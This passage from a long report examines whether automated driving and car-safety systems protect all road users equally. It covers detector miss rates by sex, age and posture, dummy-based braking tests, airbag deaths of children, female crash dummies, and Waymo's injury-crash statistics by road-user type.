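The detectors missed men and women at almost identical rates by day, but at night all eight missed women more often, and the difference was significant for six. Women's shorter average height probably doesn't explain this on its own, because it should also matter in daylight. There was a similar gap in low-contrast images. One possible cause is that women's clothing stood out less against dark backgrounds, but the researchers did not label clothing.

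The detectors missed nearly two-thirds of children at night. The gap between the miss rates for children and adults grew from 22 to 25 points, although the ratio between them fell from 2.2 to 1.7. The night images included only about 70 children, so neither change is reliable. Rain also raised miss rates for both age groups and left the gap at about 21 points. Every detector's miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the rain images included only about 20 children.

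Li and colleagues suggest developing software that adjusts the brightness and contrast of images before detection. This might help when a person appears only faintly in the image.

### Posture and hidden legs

Part of a gap between groups may come from how people stand and move. Brandão points out that children often run, play and bend down to pick things up, so their outlines vary more than adults'. None of these studies compared children and adults in the same posture, but Khoshkdahan and colleagues measured how much posture matters in general.

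They tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed from cars in 31 European cities. Annotators had already marked 17 points on each body, such as the knees and elbows, and recorded which points were hidden and which way the person faced. Software used these marks to sort people by posture. With the confidence threshold at 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5% of people on average, with these differences:

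| Comparison | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Legs together, against legs apart or bent | 6.8 points higher |
| Arms straight, against an elbow bent | 4.9 points higher |
| Side view, against front view | 3.0 points higher |
| Side view, against back view | 6.3 points higher |
| A hip, knee or ankle hidden, against visible | 21.1 points higher |
| A shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden, against visible | 12.2 points higher |
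| An eye, ear or the nose hidden, against visible | 4.7 points higher |

The side view matters most for safety because a person crossing in front of a car usually appears from the side. A person's legs are often hidden when they step out from behind a parked car. The differences between postures changed little when the researchers repeated the test using only people more than 110 pixels tall, so the small size of some people in the images does not explain those differences.

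A shortage of examples does not explain the pattern well either. About three-quarters of the people had straight arms, yet the detectors missed them more often than people with a bent elbow. Back views were the rarest of the three views but had the lowest miss rate.

The size of a gap also depends on the confidence threshold. With no minimum score, the general detector YOLOv12-X missed 5.5% of all pedestrians, and its miss rate was 4.6 percentage points higher for people with their legs together. At a threshold of 0.75, it missed 51.3% of all pedestrians and the gap was 15.7 points. A published gap therefore applies to one threshold, and a carmaker using the same software at another threshold could get a much larger or smaller gap.

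Additional training had mixed effects. Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained a smaller version, YOLOv12-S, on European pedestrian images. At the 0.75 threshold, this cut the gap for people with their legs together from 12.6 to 6.8 points but widened the gap between side and back views from 7.7 to 11.5 points.

### Wheelchairs, canes and other sensors

Standard driving datasets cannot show how often detectors miss wheelchair users. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) note in *PMMA* that collections such as KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset do not distinguish between pedestrians with and without mobility aids. They made a dataset of more than 28,000 images in a Montreal car park, where volunteers used wheelchairs, walkers and canes. They then trained seven detectors to find each person and identify the type of aid.

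The detectors were best at detecting people in wheelchairs and worst at detecting people with canes. YOLOX, which had the highest average precision overall, scored 72% for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44% for pedestrians without an aid and 9% for cane users. No detector scored above 14% for cane users.

The detectors scored low on canes because they often labelled a cane user as an ordinary pedestrian, which counted as an error. A car that made this mistake would still detect the person, but might overestimate how quickly they could cross. The high score for wheelchairs may be misleading, since these detectors had trained on many pictures of the same few wheelchairs. The volunteers were graduate students who did not use mobility aids themselves, and the camera looked down from a pole four metres high. A detector in a car, trained on few or no wheelchair users, might do much worse.

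Thermal cameras could help in the dark because they record heat instead of visible light. For *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025), Ni, Kühnel and Jiang collected 11,196 thermal images from cameras on poles at a junction, in all four seasons and at different times of day. They wanted traffic lights to detect people who need longer to cross and extend the green signal by up to six or eight seconds.

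Thermal cameras solve some problems but introduce others. Their images lack colour and fine texture and usually have a lower resolution than ordinary photographs, which makes small people and thin objects harder to recognize. The contrast between a person and the background also changes with the weather. People with mobility aids were rare in the dataset, and Ni and colleagues warn that a detector may therefore learn too little about them. Combining thermal and ordinary images does not necessarily solve this. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which detectors that used both generalized poorly because of unbalanced data.

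Many automated cars also use lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Lidar does not depend on daylight, but fewer pulses hit smaller people because they present less surface to the sensor. At the same distance, a child 1.10 metres tall will be hit by about 40% as many pulses as a 1.75-metre adult with the same proportions. Brandão warned that unbalanced datasets could be a problem for lidar too, and called for further investigation.

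The tests by skin tone, age and posture only covered pedestrians. Their results do not apply to cyclists, who move faster and have a different outline.

### From single images to a moving car

These tests score each image separately, but a car's camera takes many pictures of the same person as the car approaches. Errors in successive images are not independent, because a child who is hidden behind a parked car or too small to recognize in one image will probably be just as hard to see in the next. A detector that misses 26% of children in single images, as Faster R-CNN did, would therefore miss a child in five successive images more often than the 0.1% of the time expected if its errors were independent. Tracking software, which links detections from one image to the next, can fill in a brief gap but cannot follow someone the detector has never found.

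The labels are also coarse. Annotators judged age, sex and skin tone by appearance, using two categories for each. "Child" can mean a toddler or a twelve-year-old, and "adult" includes the elderly, so a group's average could hide a serious problem in detecting toddlers or frail older people. The largest test by age had 591 children, too few to divide reliably by age, lighting and weather at once.

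All the detectors were research models, and several were far too inaccurate to control a car. Production systems may use different training data, several sensors and a different confidence threshold, any of which could widen or narrow the gaps. The tests also did not involve braking, and they measured whether a detector found a child in a single image, not how early it first did so.

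## Track tests of production cars with dummies

Researchers use track tests to measure whether a car's sensors, software and brakes together stop it in time for a dummy in its path. They test cars that people can buy instead of research models. Most of these tests concern pedestrian automatic emergency braking, which brakes the car when it detects a person ahead.

### How a track test works

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), a report by the American motoring organisation AAA, describes a typical set-up. A driver approaches at a steady 40 km/h on straight, dry asphalt. A low robotic platform carries the dummy across the road at 5 km/h, a walking pace, starting 4 metres from the centre of the car's path. The crossing is timed so that the middle of the bumper will hit the dummy if the car does not slow down. When the car sounds a warning, the driver releases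 the accelerator within half a second but does not brake or steer. The researchers record whether and when the car brakes, and how fast it is going if it hits the dummy. They repeat each test at least five times.

The distance a car needs to stop is

v² / (2a),

where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At 40 km/h, with the brakes fully applied (about 9.8 m/s²), that is 6.3 metres. In one of AAA's night tests, a Honda Accord began braking 5.9 metres from the dummy and hit it at 17.5 km/h. In two others it began at 8.9 and 9.9 metres and stopped more than a metre short. If a car detects a smaller person three metres later than a larger one, that can be enough to cause a collision.

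### Whom the dummies represent

The standard adult dummy represents a man of average size, and the standard child dummy represents a seven-year-old. AAA's adult dummy was 71 inches (1.80 metres) tall and 20 inches (51 centimetres) wide, with moving limbs. In the usual pedestrian test of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, the adult and child dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). For Europe's car safety rating programme, Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2025) specifies an adult cyclist and a motorcyclist as well as the two pedestrians.

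These tests do not compare adults and children directly. Under the European protocol, the child dummy always comes out from behind parked cars, while the adult pedestrian dummies are always in full view. If a car hits the child dummy more often, the cause may be the parked cars rather than the child's size. The tests therefore do not confirm the age gap that researchers found on labelled street images. To test for that gap, researchers would have to send both dummies across from the same place at the same speed.

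### Umbrellas, backpacks and snow

In a study published in 2023, researchers at Transport Canada, the federal transport department, tested how much the dummy's standard appearance matters. They ran more than 1,000 tests on 13 vehicles from model years 2019 to 2021. For most of the variations, they first found the highest speed at which a car reliably avoided the standard dummy by day. They then changed the dummy's clothing, accessories or surroundings and tested the car again at that speed. Each car was near its limit, so even a small loss of performance was likely to cause a collision.

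The researchers concluded that the colour of the clothing had no significant effect but that changes to the dummy's outline did. When the adult dummy wore a hat and a dark jacket and carried a bag and an umbrella, all five cars tested hit it more often than they hit the standard dummy. Some impacts were so severe that the researchers lowered the speed for three of the cars. When the child dummy wore a backpack, four of five cars warned the driver later than before, and the fifth avoided the child only once in six runs. (The published account contradicts itself on whether the other four also hit the child more often.)

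Results varied widely between cars. When the adult dummy had the hat, dark jacket and bag but no umbrella, two cars avoided it every time and a third hit it in all five runs. Neither of the two cars tested with the adult standing on a scooter performed worse. Snow on the ground behind the dummy made four of five cars hit the adult more often and three of four hit the child more often.

These results suggest that the systems rely heavily on a person's outline and its contrast with the background. A wheelchair user, a very large person or someone bent over a walking frame also has an outline unlike the standard dummy's, so cars might brake less reliably for them too. The tests did not examine this, because every variation used the same two bodies. An umbrella, unlike a larger body, changes the outline above the shoulders and can hide part of the head, so results for one may not apply to the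 other. Each car faced only some of the variations, usually for about five runs each.

### Reflective clothing at night

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three model year 2023 small SUVs at IIHS. Each car approached at 40 km/h at night while an adult dummy crossed in front of it. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The moving strips help human drivers quickly recognize someone walking. The researchers set the lighting at the crossing to 0, 10 or 20 lux. The US government recommends 20 lux.

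In 167 trials, the Honda CR-V hit the dummy 84% of the time, the Mazda CX-5 88% and the Subaru Forester 2%. The table shows the average percentage of its speed that each car, with its headlights on low beam, lost before reaching the dummy; 100% means the car stopped in time.

| Car | Street lighting | Black clothes | White clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
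| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

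Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the dummy with reflective strips, although both slowed for it in plain black clothes when there was enough light. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered the strips as separate pieces rather than as a whole person. Road workers and emergency crews wear similar strips so that human drivers will see them, so some automatic systems may put them at a disadvantage that they do not face with an attentive driver. However, the strips in this test were on black clothing, while work clothing is usually bright orange or yellow.

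Clothing colour mattered much more here than in the Canadian tests. At 10 lux, the Honda lost 95% of its speed for white clothes and 9% for black, but at 20 lux, the Mazda lost 32% for white and 84% for black. Pale clothing therefore does not reliably make a pedestrian safer around cars with these systems.

The Subaru faced the same dummy, outfits and lighting as the other two cars and hit it once in 53 trials. A carmaker could already sell a system in 2023 that braked for all four outfits at that speed, so the Honda's and Mazda's failures came from their sensors or software rather than from a physical limit.

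The collision rates of 84% and 88% depend on the mix of outfits and lighting the researchers chose, so they are not estimates for ordinary night driving. The researchers also ran at most three trials of each combination per car and did not test for statistical significance. The finding that two cars never braked for the strips is harder to dismiss, because it held at every level of lighting and with the dummy crossing from either side.

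### Night-time braking since 2019

AAA tested clothing that road workers wear, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that meet the American "Class 3" standard. It also repeated its 2019 night tests on newer versions of the same four models. The table shows how many runs ended without a collision.

| Model | 2019 version, night | Newer version, night, standard clothes | Newer version, night, high-visibility clothes | Newer version, day, standard clothes | Newer version, day, high-visibility clothes |
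|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Total | 0 of 16 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The share of night-time collisions avoided rose from 0% to 60%, an increase far too large to be due to chance. The 2019 cars had not warned the driver either. But the Camry and the Tesla account for nine of the 12 successes. The newer Malibu still hit the crossing dummy in four of five night-time runs, although it slowed down first in three of those four.

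High-visibility clothing barely changed the night-time total, which went from 12 to 13. The Malibu avoided the dummy more often when it wore high-visibility clothing, but the Accord did worse, hitting it at full speed in all five runs without warning the driver or braking. With so few runs, chance could explain either change. A real weakness in the Accord is more plausible because the CR-V, made by the same company, also failed to slow for a dummy in reflective clothing at night.

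A collision can also count as "avoided" because of luck. In the Tesla's daytime runs with standard clothing, the car warned the driver but never applied its automatic brakes. It slowed only because its motor recovers energy when the driver releases the accelerator. It hit the dummy at about 26 km/h in two runs and missed it by 14 to 22 centimetres in the other three, probably because the dummy had just enough time to move clear.

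### Motorcycles

IIHS also rates how well cars brake for vehicles ahead of them. In 2024 it raised the test speeds to 31, 37 and 43 mph and added a motorcycle and a lorry to the original car target. Alaniz (2025), in *Most Auto-Braking Systems Actually Work Now, Says IIHS*, lists results for 30 models, of which 16 rated good, six acceptable, one marginal and seven poor.

The institute called motorcycle tests "the most common stumbling block". Cars rated good stopped for the car target, and most also stopped for the motorcycle. None of the cars rated acceptable avoided the motorcycle at 43 mph, and some hit it at more than 25 mph. Every car rated poor hit it even at 31 mph. These weaker systems therefore gave less protection to riders, who have no vehicle body around them, than to people in cars. The best models, like the Subaru at night, show that this gap can be closed.

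Results improved quickly after IIHS made its test harder. Only two of the first ten cars tested in early 2024 earned a good or acceptable rating, compared with 22 of the 30 on the later list. The two groups contained different models, so part of the improvement may come from which cars the institute chose.

### People whom no dummy represents

None of these tests used a dummy in a wheelchair or with a walking frame or cane, used a small or large adult dummy, or varied the dummy's skin tone. There appear to be no published track tests of production cars that did any of these things. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because claims that automated cars protect everyone equally depend on how well the cars protect these groups.

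The existing results provide only weak evidence. An adult 1.50 metres tall is between the two standard dummies in height, so a car that brakes reliably for both will probably brake for that adult too. A wheelchair user differs from both in outline and movement, so success with the standard dummies is much weaker evidence that a car will brake for one. Skin covers only a small part of a clothed dummy, and the Canadian tests found no clear effect even from jacket colour, which is indirect evidence against a large skin-tone effect by day. The question remains open at night, when clothing colour sharply changed the results in the IIHS tests. Researchers could investigate it cheaply by changing only the colour of the dummy's face and hands.

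### The American braking rule

In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) decided to make automatic emergency braking compulsory in new cars, vans, light trucks and small buses weighing up to 10,000 pounds when loaded. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) sets out the rule, known as FMVSS 127. The system must brake for both vehicles and pedestrians, and the pedestrian tests take place in darkness as well as daylight. According to NHTSA, 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark. The agency estimates that the whole rule will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

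4activeSystems, which makes test dummies, lists the pedestrian scenarios in its *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*. An adult or child crosses from the left or right, or a pedestrian stands in the car's path. The car fails if it touches the dummy, even if it slows down first. Pedestrian braking must work at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), according to Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026). Stopping from that speed takes about 21 metres, more than three times the distance needed at 40 km/h.

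The rule does not specifically cover people on bicycles, scooters or motorcycles, or people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes, as Streetsblog NYC's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024) reports. Carmakers may still design their systems to brake for these people, but they can comply without showing that the systems do. According to Streetsblog NYC, NHTSA has said it wants to explore other test dummies.

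The rule may also take effect later than planned. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that a court challenge has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal to preliminary tests in which 2025 models could not consistently avoid collisions at high speed or in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay" in a statement quoted by Perez.

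The track results support part of each argument. The Accord and the Malibu would need large improvements to pass at night even at 40 km/h, which fits the regulator's account. The Camry and the Forester show that reliable night-time braking at that speed was already possible, although neither AAA nor IIHS tested their pedestrian braking at 45 mph. A later deadline gives weaker carmakers time to catch up, but it also lets them spend another two years selling systems that miss pedestrians in the dark.

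### What Euro NCAP rewards

Euro NCAP rates cars and cannot ban them, but it tests more kinds of road user than the American rule does. Its 2026 protocol awards up to 60 points for avoiding frontal collisions: 24 in tests with other cars, 16 with motorcyclists, 10 with pedestrians and 10 with cyclists. The pedestrian tests include adults walking along the road, crossing it, or crossing a side street as the car turns. The test with a child coming out from behind parked cars is worth 2.5 of the 10 pedestrian points. Night tests include both adults and children.

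Carmakers predict how their systems will perform across a range of speeds and impact positions, and a laboratory checks a random selection of these predictions on the track. To score any points, a system must detect an adult walking as slowly as 3 km/h, by day and at night. This should help some older and disabled people, although the dummy still has the body of an average-sized man.

The protocol gives carmakers some credit for coping with differences in appearance, including colour, accessories and shape. Carmakers must support their claims with data from real driving, but the laboratory does not check these claims on the track. Under the scoring formula, this credit is worth about 0.11 of the 10 pedestrian points, so a carmaker could ignore variation in appearance with almost no effect on its score. The targets do not include a wheelchair user or a small adult.

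### How a standard dummy can narrow design

Using the same dummy everywhere makes results comparable between laboratories. If one laboratory used a tall dummy in white and another a short one in black, nobody could tell whether a difference in results came from the cars or the dummies. Consistency matters even more when the test is a legal requirement, because a carmaker must be able to find out in advance whether its car will pass.

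The drawback is that engineers know exactly which body and clothes their system will face. If they must choose between improving braking for the standard dummy and improving it for wheelchair users, only the first will raise the car's score. Kidd and Spivey warn that the requirements for standard dummies "may encourage narrow design". The Honda CR-V may be an example. It had earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's night test with the usual dummies, yet it did not slow in any trial when the dummy wore a reflective jacket or strips. This does not prove that the test caused the weakness, since the Subaru did well with the usual dummies and with almost every variation.

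Kidd and Spivey, like AAA, recommend that testing organisations vary the dummy's clothing. Testers could also vary bodies and mobility aids while keeping the tests consistent. A laboratory could keep a fixed set of dummies, including a wheelchair user and a small adult, and choose among them at random for each car, as Euro NCAP already does with speeds and impact positions. Carmakers would know the set in advance but not which dummies they would face, so they would have to design for all of them.

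## Crash records and who gains when total injuries fall

Crash records, unlike tests with dummies, can show whether a safety system prevents deaths and injuries among real people. But total injuries can fall even if some groups don't benefit. In the 1990s, American airbags saved thousands of adults while making the front seat more dangerous for young children.

### How airbags saved adults and killed children

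When sensors detect a severe frontal crash, a control unit automatically fires the frontal airbag. Early systems applied this one rule regardless of who was in the seat. The bag has to fill in less than 50 milliseconds, before the person begins to move forward, so it bursts out with great force. Anyone within two or three inches of it at that moment can suffer fatal head or neck injuries.

NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) lists 296 people killed by airbags in crashes of low or moderate severity by January 2009. They were 191 children, 92 adult drivers and 13 adult passengers. Of the 105 adults, 39 were women no taller than 5 feet 2 inches (1.57 metres). The agency estimates that airbags had saved 28,244 people by the same date, about 95 for each person they killed.

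That ratio does not show the result for children. Kahane (2006), in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, compared deaths caused by airbags with all front-seat deaths in frontal crashes. The table covers cars with the original airbags from 1990 to 2003.

| Person | Deaths in frontal crashes | Deaths the airbag caused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants under 1 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
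| Children aged 1 to 5 | 158 | 80 | 51% |
| Children aged 6 to 10 | 117 | 37 | 32% |
| Children aged 11 and 12 | 34 | 2 | 6% |
| Passengers aged 13 and over | 3,899 | 9 | 0.2% |
| Drivers | 29,361 | 78 | 0.3% |

Early airbags raised the overall risk of death for children up to about age 10. Short women faced more danger from the airbag than other adults, but much less than children did. Among the most vulnerable drivers in the study, unbelted women aged 70 or over and under 5 feet 3 inches tall, the airbag caused 7 of 180 deaths, or about 4%.

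### The test behind the design

To sell a car with airbags, a manufacturer had to crash it into a rigid barrier at 30 mph, once with belted dummies and once with unbelted ones. The tests specified only dummies the size of an average man, as NHTSA noted in the Federal Register (1998). The unbelted test made sense when regulators wrote it, because few people wore seat belts. Only 14% of drivers did in 1983, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010). But a bag that can stop a large unbelted man needs a lot of gas very quickly, and some manufacturers met the test with bags that came out at high pressure and speed.

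In the 1970s, researchers showed in laboratory simulations that an airbag could injure a child close to it. A government analysis in 1980 still predicted that airbags would, on balance, protect small children. In 1991, NHTSA warned parents not to put rear-facing infant seats in front of an airbag. Older children turned out to be at risk too, because many wore no belt and slid forward when the driver braked before a crash.

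NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) points out that the victims were all very close to the airbag when it fired, though they differed in height, weight, sex and age. The early systems measured the crash but not the person's position, so a neutral rule had a disparate impact on short drivers, who sit closer to the wheel to reach the pedals, and on infants in rear-facing seats, whose heads are next to the dashboard.

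Manufacturers doubted that gentler airbags would pass the unbelted barrier test, so in March 1997 NHTSA let them use a milder sled test instead. They redesigned most airbags for the 1998 and 1999 models. On average, the peak pressure of passenger airbags fell by 13%, and the pressure built up 18% more slowly.

Regulators predicted that weaker airbags would prevent 44% of the deaths that airbags caused among children aged 1 to 12, but might increase deaths among unbelted adults by up to 16%. The results were better than predicted for both groups. Between 1998 and 2003, airbags killed 83% fewer children per registered vehicle in cars with the weaker airbags than in older cars. In frontal crashes, the overall risk of death fell by 45% for children in the front seat and did not change measurably for drivers, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5% fall to a 4% rise.

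Comparing the same years matters because parents were also moving children to the back seat. In crash data from three states, the share of infants and toddlers riding in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001.

The 2000 rule went further, requiring airbags that switch off for children, inflate gently or respond to a person who is too close. Manufacturers phased them in from September 2003. DOT, the US Department of Transportation, announced new test dummies representing children aged one, three and six and a small woman. NHTSA was unsure how fast the unbelted barrier test should be, and chose the lower of two proposed speeds, 25 mph, because it involved the least uncertainty for the people most at risk. By 2008, confirmed airbag deaths had fallen to one a year.

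### Women and the male dummy

Women are still somewhat more likely than men to die in a similar crash. According to NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026), their risk was 18.3% higher than men's in cars from model years 1960 to 2009. For people in the front seats of 2010 to 2020 models, the difference was 6.3%, a statistically significant decrease. Women also have higher odds of most kinds of moderate injury, including leg injuries in frontal crashes. For most kinds of serious injury, the difference was not significant.

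These figures do not show how much of the gap comes from testing with male dummies, because the small female dummy was only one of the changes over the same period. Belts and airbags also improved in several ways.

US regulators have tested cars with female as well as male dummies since the airbag rule of 2000 took effect, but the rule's female dummy is at the 5th percentile for size, so about 95% of women are larger. Designers of early dummies also modeled the small woman by scaling down the average man. Regulatory and consumer tests still use a model of the average man to represent the average adult, according to *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests* (Svensson, 2026).

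Svensson tested dummies of an average woman and an average man in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4, in rear impacts at 16 km/h. Injury records had already shown that these seats protected women's and men's necks differently. The two dummies moved in noticeably different ways, so testing one poorly predicted how the other would move. The test covered only two seats, and it examined whiplash rather than fatal injuries.

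The new American dummy, THOR-05F, has a shape and response derived from female bodies, according to DOT. It still represents a small woman, not an average one. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) dates the release of the dummy's design documents to November 2025. The release did not oblige anyone to use the dummy, despite the NBC News headline *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies*. Carmakers can buy it and experiment with it, but the government must issue a final rule before adopting it. NBC News reported that it was not expected in new-car safety testing until 2027 or 2028.

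Engineers had to redesign the dummy's chest after tests in a rear seat at 56 km/h damaged parts and sensors, and the improved version survived the same test. NHTSA is still developing the injury criteria, which convert the forces on the dummy into a woman's risk of injury.

### Emergency braking on real roads

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking prevents crashes, but some pedestrians get no measurable benefit. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) describes a study by Jessica Cicchino, the institute's vice-president of research. She used nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes to compare vehicles of the same model with and without the system, adjusting for headlights and for drivers' age, sex and other characteristics. Vehicles with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries.

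For nearly 650 of the crashes, Cicchino also knew the lighting, the speed limit and whether the car was turning.

| Conditions | Change in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% lower |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with street lighting | 33% lower |
| Night, without street lighting | no difference |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | 32% lower |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | 34% lower |
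| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | no difference |
| Car turning | no difference |

Suppose 20 of every 100 pedestrian crashes happen on unlit roads at night. A system that prevents a third of the other 80 and none of these 20 would prevent about 27 crashes overall, which matches the headline figure. Pedestrians on unlit roads at night would gain nothing, and their share of the remaining crashes would rise from 20% to 27%.

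The 27% also cannot be applied to deaths, which happen mostly in the dark. According to NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety*, 7,080 pedestrians were killed in the United States in 2024, up from 6,205 in 2019, although the braking systems had become far more common by 2024.

The study covered cars from model years 2017 to 2020, so its results probably understate the performance of the best current systems, which brake much more reliably at night in track tests. The results may still be accurate for many of the cars on the road, because drivers keep cars for years.

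### Waymo's record by class of road user

The best evidence on how driverless taxis affect different road users comes from Waymo, which publishes its crash rates alongside an estimate for human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares the number of Waymo crashes that injured someone with the estimated number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's published counts, assuming the human estimate is exact.

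| Type of injury crash | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

Injury crashes were greatly reduced for all three classes of vulnerable road user, by at least as much as the roughly 81% reduction for all other injury crashes combined. The smallest reduction was 48%, for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of these that caused an injury, against 169 expected. They make up nearly half of its remaining injury crashes, and the people hurt in them are mostly inside vehicles.

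The benefit also varied by city. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles, where its own crash rate was higher and the human rate was much lower.

### How Waymo estimates the human figure

The human benchmark takes four steps:

1. Waymo takes police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and divides by the miles that people drove there.
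2. It raises the injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so 68 recorded crashes become 100.
3. It gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.
4. It multiplies the result by its own mileage to get the expected number of crashes.

Waymo's own count comes from the reports that a federal order requires operators of driverless cars to file. It includes any crash in which the Waymo car hit something or was hit and anyone was allegedly injured, regardless of who was at fault.

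The second step has a large effect on the benchmark, but without it the reductions would still be about 89% for pedestrians, 80% for cyclists and 73% for motorcyclists. Waymo's use of one national correction for everybody is a more serious concern when comparing groups. If people report injuries to cyclists less often than injuries to pedestrians, the benchmark for cyclists is too low, and cyclists have gained more than the table shows.

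The benchmark also does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it measures the effect of replacing the average driver, not an alert driver in a new car. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent-model cars.

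Another possible distortion is that Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, so there are fewer people inside to injure. That could make the overall injury rate misleadingly low, but it cannot explain why the cars injure fewer pedestrians.

Outside critics, according to Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, object that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, that severe crashes are so rare that the counts are small, and that much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. They want more independent evaluations. Waymo (2026), however, quotes Carol Flannagan, a professor at the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, who thinks the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions.

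Waymo also publishes the identifier of every crash report it counts, so outsiders can check its totals more easily than its choice of benchmark. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids that choice by comparing the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars. This comparison needs no mileage data and covers every company that files reports. It shows which types of crash have become relatively less common, but not whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

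### Do cyclists gain less than pedestrians?

According to the June figures, Waymo's cars had 7 crashes with pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65. Pedestrians therefore face 7.5% of the risk that human drivers would pose to them, and cyclists face 13.8%. Both groups are far safer, but the number of cyclist crashes per pedestrian crash is 1.8 times as high with Waymo (1.29) as it would be with human drivers (0.70).

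This looks like a disparity, and it looked worse in slightly earlier figures. In Waymo's data to the end of March, the reductions were 93% for pedestrians and 84% for cyclists, leaving risks of about 7% and 16%. The ratio had grown 2.3-fold using these rounded percentages, or 2.2-fold using the counts. Over the next three months, Waymo recorded one more injury crash with a pedestrian and none with a cyclist, which was enough to lower the increase to 1.8-fold.

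The counts are too small to establish that cyclists gained less than pedestrians. Cyclists account for 41% of the expected crashes with cyclists and pedestrians, so if both groups had gained equally, about 6.6 of Waymo's 16 such crashes would have involved a cyclist. Nine did, and chance would produce 9 or more about one time in six. The 95% interval for the change in the ratio of cyclist to pedestrian crashes runs from 0.6 to 5.8, which includes a relative gain for cyclists, no change (1.0) and a large relative loss. The ratio of motorcyclist to pedestrian crashes grew 2.5-fold, but its interval, 0.8 to 8.0, also includes no change.

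If the current rates continued exactly, Waymo would need about 700 million miles before the difference between cyclists and pedestrians became statistically significant. At 4 million miles a week, that would take about two more years.

If the difference is real, engineers would have a reason to work on cyclist safety next, but cyclists would still have no reason to prefer human drivers, who would injure about seven times as many of them.

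### What the federal crash reports leave out

NHTSA discovered which people airbags were killing because its investigators examined each case. Their files on infants list the child's age, sex, height and weight, the type of seat and how it was secured. The reports on driverless cars contain much less about the people involved. They give the worst injury but not the number of people injured. The federal form appears to have no field for an injured person's race, age, disability or body size, although the written description of the crash may mention one of these.

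The missing information could hide a large disparity. Suppose human drivers would have injured a child in 10 of the 93 expected pedestrian crashes. The table shows two ways Waymo could have reached its total of seven.

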